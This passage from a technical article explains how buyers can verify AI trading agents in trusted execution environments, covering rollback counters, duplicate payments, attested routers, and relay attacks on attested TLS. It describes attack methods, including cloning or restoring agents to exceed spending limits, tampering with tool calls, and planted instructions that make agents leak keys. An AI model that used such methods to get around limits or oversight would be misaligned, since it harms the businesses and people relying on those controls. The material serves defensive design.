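A monotonic counter is a number that software can increase but never decrease. Measured code increases the counter $c$ whenever it saves the agent's state, and includes the new value $v$ in the saved copy. After a restart, the code accepts a copy only if $v = c$. In the example, the counter is 5 after the fifth purchase. Copy 1 has $v = 1$, so the code rejects it.

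Hardware counters can be slow and wear out. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) measured Intel SGX's counters and found that each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds. Their memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. An agent would reach that limit in about 24 days if it saved its state every two seconds, or in two years if it saved once a minute. Reinstalling Intel's platform software also deleted all the counters.

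Other hardware may last longer. *CRISP* (2024) reports that TPM counters have similar problems and instead uses a counter in an eMMC storage chip, which is faster and more durable. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reduces wear in software by increasing the hardware counter once at startup instead of at every update. Before a restart, it sets the database's version number to match the counter. After a crash, the two numbers would not match, so the service would refuse to start without help.

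Crashes cause problems for ordinary counters too. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a server that crashes after the counter increases but before the new state reaches the disk. The newest saved copy then appears out of date, and the program may wrongly report an attack by an honest host. A counter tied to one machine also makes the agent hard to move to another.

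Nimble instead keeps the record in an outside ledger, a list to which programs can add entries but from which they cannot remove any. Small programs called endorsers, each in its own TEE, remember the latest entry and have no command for going back to an earlier one. Before paying \$50 for another part, the buyer's agent would do the following:

1. It signs a new state, "entry 6, \$950 spent", and stores it on the host's disk.
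2. It asks the ledger to add a hash of this state as entry 6.
3. It sends the payment only after enough endorsers have confirmed the entry.

After a restart, the agent sends the ledger a nonce. The endorsers sign the nonce together with the latest entry, and the agent accepts only the saved state that matches that entry. If the machine crashed after saving a state to disk but before adding it to the ledger, the disk would be one entry ahead. The agent could then check its own signature on the newer state and finish adding it to the ledger.

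Angel and colleagues measured delays of under 3.2 milliseconds when the ledger used a fast in-memory store, and about 30 milliseconds for writes to Microsoft's Azure Table service. Matetic and colleagues spread the counters across a group of machines, so an attacker would have to reset every machine to roll back the state. This design added 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. These delays are much shorter than the seconds a model takes to plan a purchase.

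The cloud provider can still cut the agent off from the ledger, but this only stops the agent from spending. Anyone relying on the limit should check that the measured code waits for the ledger's confirmation before it pays, and that it accepts confirmations only from the right endorsers.

### Two copies at once

A dishonest host can also get around a limit without restoring an old state. It could start two copies of the buyer's agent from the latest state, in which the agent has spent \$900. Each copy would have \$100 left, so together they could bring the total to \$1,100. A seller could also run two copies of its agent to promise the same 500 pumps to two customers, and both copies would produce valid quotes.

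The ledger's entry numbers prevent this. If both copies of the buyer's agent try to add entry 6 for a \$100 purchase, the ledger accepts only one. The other copy has to read the new entry, which shows that the agent has spent the full \$1,000. Fernandez and Brito (2023) instead use TEE-supported leases to control how many copies of a program can run.

The buyer's company could also avoid the problem by having the payment service enforce the limit. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment system that checks the budget before completing each payment and accepts each payment token only once. In tests, the system blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token. Restoring or copying the agent would then not give it more money, provided nobody could roll back the payment service's own records.

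### Repeated payments after an ordinary restart

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can recover from errors, but an honest restart from the newest checkpoint can also cause harm. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Safe to Resume?* with LangGraph, a popular framework. A user approved an invoice, and LangGraph saved a checkpoint. The agent paid, but when it asked for a receipt, an attacker's server returned an error. LangGraph restarted from the checkpoint, where the payment still appeared to be due, and the agent paid again. A monotonic counter would not have prevented the second payment, because this checkpoint was the latest.

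Changing whether the agent acts or records first doesn't solve the problem. The researchers built 96 workflows with actions such as payments and messages, and interrupted each between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first, 90 workflows failed after the restart, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded the action first, 93 failed, typically because the agent skipped an action it had recorded but never taken.

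Payment services often prevent duplicates by giving each request an ID and ignoring a second request with the same ID. This fails if the model writes the ID. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a bank transfer. In all 10 trials, the agent made up a new ID, which produced a duplicate payment. In another test, a restored agent still held a single-use approval that it had already used. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

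Measured code should create the payment ID and save it in the ledger with the amount and recipient before sending anything. If the agent crashes, it can resend exactly the same request. The payment service will complete the payment if the first request never arrived, and ignore the repeat if it did.

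## Deciding what to accept from an agent that uses outside services

The buyer has to trust the payment service to ignore duplicate requests, because the agent's TEE cannot measure another company's server. Many agents depend on other companies for much more than payments. The pump seller's agent might call a model through a provider's API, look up delivery times on a carrier's tool server, and read search results about competing pumps.

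Three recent designs can provide evidence of where a service's reply came from and whether anyone changed it on the way. It is much harder to show that the service ran the model it advertises or that the reply is true.

### An attested router between the agent and the model

Many agents reach their models through a router, a service that forwards requests to several providers and handles the accounts and bills. An ordinary router decrypts every message, so its operator can read the buyer's specification or change an offer of \$400 to \$320 on its way back from the model. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router that decrypts messages only inside an AWS Nitro enclave:

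1. The client reviews and rebuilds the router's published code in advance and records the expected measurement.
2. A small program beside the agent, called the sidecar, sends the enclave a nonce. The enclave returns a quote containing the nonce and a hash of the connection's certificate.
3. The sidecar sends the request only if the quote passes every check.
4. The untrusted host chooses an account and names a provider. The enclave looks up the provider's address in its measured image, so the host cannot substitute its own server.
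5. The enclave forwards the request and the reply without changing the content of either.

Some attested gateways let the client check the evidence only after it has sent the message, when a dishonest operator would already have it.

The researchers tried four attacks on an ordinary router. They rewrote a tool call, replaced a software package with a malicious one of a similar name, made such changes only when a chosen trigger appeared, and searched the traffic for secrets. All four attacks worked on the ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The code that handles decrypted messages is only 851 lines long, so reviewing it is realistic. In a small trial, one coding agent found eight of the ten faults the researchers had planted, and another found all ten.

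In the pump sale, the router's client is the seller's harness. If the measured harness includes the sidecar's check, the seller's attestation quote covers that check. But the provider still receives the specification in plain text. The router's operator can also see the size and timing of the encrypted messages, and an observer can sometimes use these to reconstruct parts of a streamed answer.

### Signed statements passed along a chain

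*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding signed statements to existing APIs, with or without a TEE, in response to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. An audit that Guan cites identified 17 such services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Of the endpoints the audit evaluated, 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity.

In AEX, the service adds a field to its reply that contains a hash of the request, a hash of the reply and a signature. The client recomputes both hashes. It can also require this field, in which case a service that cannot supply it should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

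Servers along the way may change a request for legitimate reasons, such as adding a safety instruction. Each server that does so signs a receipt linking the hash of the request it received to the hash of the one it passed on. The receipts must form an unbroken chain, and similar receipts cover changes to replies. If the seller's gateway added "never mention defects" to every request, its receipt would show that it changed the text, but not what it added.

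The client should accept only the official provider's key, since an unofficial service can sign a false statement with its own.

### Notarized transcripts

*VET Your Agent* describes an Agent Identity Document, a file that lists an agent's model and tools along with a method for verifying each one's replies. For outside services that handle secrets, the researchers recommend Web Proofs:

1. The agent's operator opens a TLS connection to the provider jointly with a notary, which is a separate server. Neither can complete the session without the other, but only the operator can read the messages.
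2. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
3. The operator shows the verifier selected parts of the transcript, leaving out secrets such as its API key.
4. The verifier checks those parts against the notary's signature.

The provider sees an ordinary connection and doesn't have to change anything. For public data such as market prices, the researchers suggest a faster method, a proxy in a TEE that reads the messages and attests to them. They measured the average time per message for both:

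| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | First notarized message | 32nd notarized message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The paper says notarized calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones, but by the 32nd message, calls to four of the five models took longer than that. Each request repeats the whole conversation, so the transcripts keep growing. Summarizing older messages would help.

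The seller also chooses which parts of a transcript to reveal. If it hides the system prompt, the buyer can confirm that the provider sent the answer "no defects on record", but can't rule out that the prompt contained an instruction to give that answer.

### What the three designs cost and leave out

| | Attested router | Signed statements | Notarized transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest conclusion | Reviewed code carried the messages unchanged to and from an approved provider | The signer vouches that this reply belongs to this request | The named server sent this reply to this request |
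| Measured cost | About 6 ms for a small request, 183 ms for 4 MB, and 12 ms per new session | 0.5 to 1.5 ms to verify, with a simulator in place of a model | 16% to 77% more time for the first message; 1.9 to 7.9 times the direct call by the 32nd |
| Stated exclusions | Dishonest providers, harmful model output, attacks on the hardware | Truth, hidden prompts, the identity of the model's weights | Dishonest services, replayed proofs, withheld replies |
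| Who must cooperate | The router's operator and the client | The provider or gateway that signs, and any server that rewrites messages | The agent's operator and a notary |

A seller could adopt the router or the notary today without the model provider's help. But if the provider secretly switched to a cheaper model, the evidence from all three designs would still pass verification. A notarized search result may also be wrong or contain a planted instruction.

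### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

A quote can be genuine and fresh without coming from the machine at the other end of the connection. Suppose the seller's agent puts only the buyer's nonce in its report data. An attacker can then carry out a relay attack:

1. The buyer's software connects to the attacker's server and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker sends the same nonce to the seller's agent, which returns a quote containing it.
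3. The attacker passes the quote to the buyer.
4. The buyer's software finds a valid signature, the expected measurement and the right nonce, so it sends the specification to the attacker.

Transport binding is meant to prevent this. If the quote also covers the server's public key, the buyer can detect an attacker who uses a different key. But this works only while the server's private key stays inside the TEE. An attacker who obtains that key can complete the connection with the buyer while the real agent supplies the quote.

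In July 2026, news outlets reported a flaw in attested TLS, the family of protocols that combine TLS with attestation. SC Magazine UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* warned that an attacker could silently redirect connections to a compromised machine. The reports drew on formal analyses by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors. The main analysis of relay attacks is *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), which used ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks.

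The analysis covers designs that produce the evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on keys. For evidence $ev$ and session secrets $x$ and $y$, a secure design should satisfy

$$\text{Client}(ev, x) \wedge \text{Server}(ev, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

If the client accepts evidence in a session with secret $x$, and the attested server produced that evidence in a session with secret $y$, the two sessions must be the same. The researchers tested seven choices of report data, made up of nonces, the server's public key, an early session value and combinations of these, and found relay attacks against all seven.

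The underlying problem is timing. The key that encrypts application data, such as the buyer's specification, is created late in the handshake, after the server has sent its evidence. The researchers' repair ties the evidence to an earlier handshake key, but not to this one.

A later account, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, lists the affected designs:

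- Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs, published its first advisory in March. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* gives the affected versions as 0.4.0 to 0.8.2.
- Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing were still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its trial implementation in July.
- Privasys, another vendor, archived its vulnerable code in September and moved to attestation after the handshake.
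- Three draft protocols submitted to the IETF are vulnerable, one of which its authors withdrew in July.

The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but how much it matters depends on what a design binds. A design that binds only a nonce fails against any attacker who can intercept the connection. Contrast and Meta's updated specification both bind a nonce and a public key. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Sardar (2026) acknowledges that the security of such bindings also depends on the private key not leaking. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, a leak would require a physical attack on the machine.

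That seems optimistic for agents. A bug could expose the key, or the operator could create it outside the TEE and load it later. An agent that can read files might print its key in response to a planted instruction. Sardar and colleagues add that a quote doesn't show whether the program generated its key properly. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success.

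Attestation after the handshake avoids the timing problem. Both ends can derive a value called an exporter from the finished session's secrets, and the TEE puts this value in its report data. An attacker in the middle has separate sessions with the buyer and the seller's agent. The sessions have different exporters, so the buyer's software rejects the quote. The buyer must hold back confidential data until this check succeeds.

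*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends attesting the TEE first, then giving it a shared secret and using that secret to set up the connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells such a system. The approach still needs a safe way to deliver the secret, such as encrypting it with a key that only the attested TEE holds.

The buyer must also check whose TEE it has reached. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined two protocols that replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence, and found that an attacker could divert the client to a different server. In the pump example, the honest and dishonest sellers run the same image, so the dishonest seller could pose as the honest one with a valid attestation quote. To prevent this, the buyer's software should require both a session-bound quote and an ordinary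 certificate in the seller's name.

### How language models respond to attestation results

Even when the evidence is sound, a model may not respond to it sensibly. *Security awareness in LLM agents* reports a test in which 10 models each played a seller's agent, and an investor's agent asked about the seller's invention. The setting was a proposed kind of negotiation in which a TEE deletes everything the agents said if they don't reach a deal. An agent that trusts this arrangement can safely describe the invention in full.

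The researchers used 10 inventions and four conditions and ran each combination five times per model, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The table shows the averages for all 10 models and for three of them:

| What the agent read | All models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
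| You are not in a TEE | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.294 |
| You are in a TEE | 0.445 | 0.211 | 0.237 | 0.569 |
| You are in a TEE, and attestation passed | 0.468 | 0.250 | 0.640 | 0.163 |
| You are in a TEE, but attestation failed | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

An unsupported claim raised disclosure by almost half on average, and a passing attestation raised it only another 5%. The effect of a pass varied widely between models. Seven disclosed more and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.531. When the attestation failed, all 10 models disclosed 40% to 99% less than they had with the claim alone.

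To compare models, the researchers calculated an index from the change $C$ that the claim caused and the further change $A$ that the pass caused:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{A}{|C| + |A|}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, $C = 0.053$ and $A = 0.403$, which gives an index of 0.88. This model responded mainly to the attestation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.60 because the pass made it more guarded. Across all 10 models, the index ranged from −0.81 to 0.97.

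The experiment used no real TEE, and the attestation result was just text from a simulated tool, so a model that still withheld information after a pass was not necessarily wrong. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of trust, since a model may withhold information for other reasons. Models released since March 2026 may respond differently. But no model can verify an attestation just by reading the result, because whoever controls its context can write "attestation passed".

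### Leaving the decision to fixed code

The buyer should use fixed code to decide whether to accept the evidence. Fixed code always gives the same answer for the same evidence, a reviewer can check its rules in advance, and a planted sentence can't make it skip a check.

The code also has to control the confidential data, because if the specification is already in the model's context, the model can disclose it regardless of the verdict. The buyer's harness should keep the specification out of the context and attach it to a message only after the checks pass. The AEGIS sidecar similarly holds back the agent's whole request until it has verified the router.

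Fixed rules cope badly with evidence that nobody anticipated. An auditor's report might approve the seller's prompt but include a serious reservation on page 12, which a model could notice and a signature check would miss. The buyer can use both by letting the model lower a limit but never raise it:

$$\text{limit} = \min(\text{limit}_{\text{code}},\ \text{limit}_{\text{model}})$$

This arrangement uses the models' consistent caution after a failed attestation. If a planted instruction makes the model too suspicious, the buyer may lose a sale, but it does not reveal its secrets. If the code doesn't recognize a piece of evidence, that evidence should go to a person, perhaps with a recommendation from the model.

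Fixed code can also contain errors. The WhatsApp app didn't check at first whether evidence was fresh, and one of the Cocos AI advisories describes a verifier that could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data. The buyer should test its own verifier with a wrong nonce, an old quote, an empty field and a quote from another session, and confirm that it rejects each one.

The verifier should also return more than "valid" or "invalid". Guan recommends separate results for complete, interrupted and altered replies, and for replies with no statement. The buyer's code could then retry after an interruption but stop the sale after an alteration.

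### The buyer's decision

How much evidence the buyer needs depends on what it could lose. Let $G$ be the gain if the seller keeps its promises, $L$ the loss if it doesn't, and $p$ the probability that it doesn't, given the evidence. Going ahead pays on average if $(1-p)G > pL$, or

$$p < \frac{G}{G + L}$$

Suppose the 500 pumps cost \$200,000 and the deal would save the buyer \$20,000 compared with the next supplier. If the buyer pays in advance and could lose the whole price, it should go ahead only if $p$ is below about 9%. With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the pumps arrive and pass inspection. If this limits the loss to \$5,000 in fees and delay, the threshold rises to 80%. No sensible buyer would deal with a seller that likely to cheat, but the calculation shows that escrow may reduce the financial risk more cheaply than further attestation, although it can't protect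 the specification.

The table below lists a response to each piece of evidence. The \$8,000 spending cap is an example of an amount the buyer could afford to lose.

| Evidence | Strongest conclusion | What remains unmeasured | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quote, or a quote that fails a check | None about the seller's program | Everything | Refuse to send the specification; a person may still order at public prices |
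| Valid quote with the buyer's nonce but no link to the session | A genuine TEE somewhere runs this code | Who is at the other end of the connection | Refuse to send anything confidential |
| Session-bound quote and a certificate in the seller's name | The connection ends in the seller's TEE, which runs this code | Prompt, data, memory and outside services | Rely only on the code's invariants, and cap orders at \$8,000 |
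| Prompt and tool list with hashes that an auditor has signed | The agent loaded text that the auditor approved | How the model responds to that text | Send only the technical details needed for an offer, and only if measured code restricts where they can go |
| Guardrail proof or run record | Measured code applied the stated rules to this offer | Whether the inputs were true | Accept list-price offers automatically, up to the cap |
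| Recent PASS from a run-time check | The monitor found no forbidden change when it last looked | Changes since then, and most of the agent's data | Require a new check before sending the specification and before accepting an offer |
| Evidence from a router, signer or notary about an outside model | The reply reached the agent as the provider or signer issued it | Which model ran, and whether its answer is true | Treat the answer as the seller's claim, put it in the contract, and assume the provider can read the specification |
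| Outside ledger's confirmation of the agent's saved state | The host has not restored an older state | Whether the saved notes are true | Rely on totals that measured code keeps, but not on the notes |
| Signed reservation from an independent warehouse | The warehouse says it has set aside 500 pumps | Whether the pumps work | Pay into escrow until delivery and inspection |
| Complete list of bulletins signed by the manufacturer | The manufacturer has published no other bulletins | Faults that it has not published | Have an engineer read the bulletins and approve the order |

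When several rows apply to the same action, the buyer's code should follow the strictest response. For example, a warehouse reservation doesn't justify sending the specification over a connection that might end at an attacker's server.

Suppose the seller runs its model inside its own TEE and supplies everything that applies except the manufacturer's list. Its agent says there are no defects on record. The buyer's code sends the dimensions and pressure rating but withholds the deadline. It orders 20 pumps for \$8,000, and an engineer runs them above 80 °C. If the shaft seals hold, a manager approves the other 480 and the buyer pays \$192,000 into escrow. If the seals fail, the buyer loses at most \$8,000 and cancels the rest of the order.
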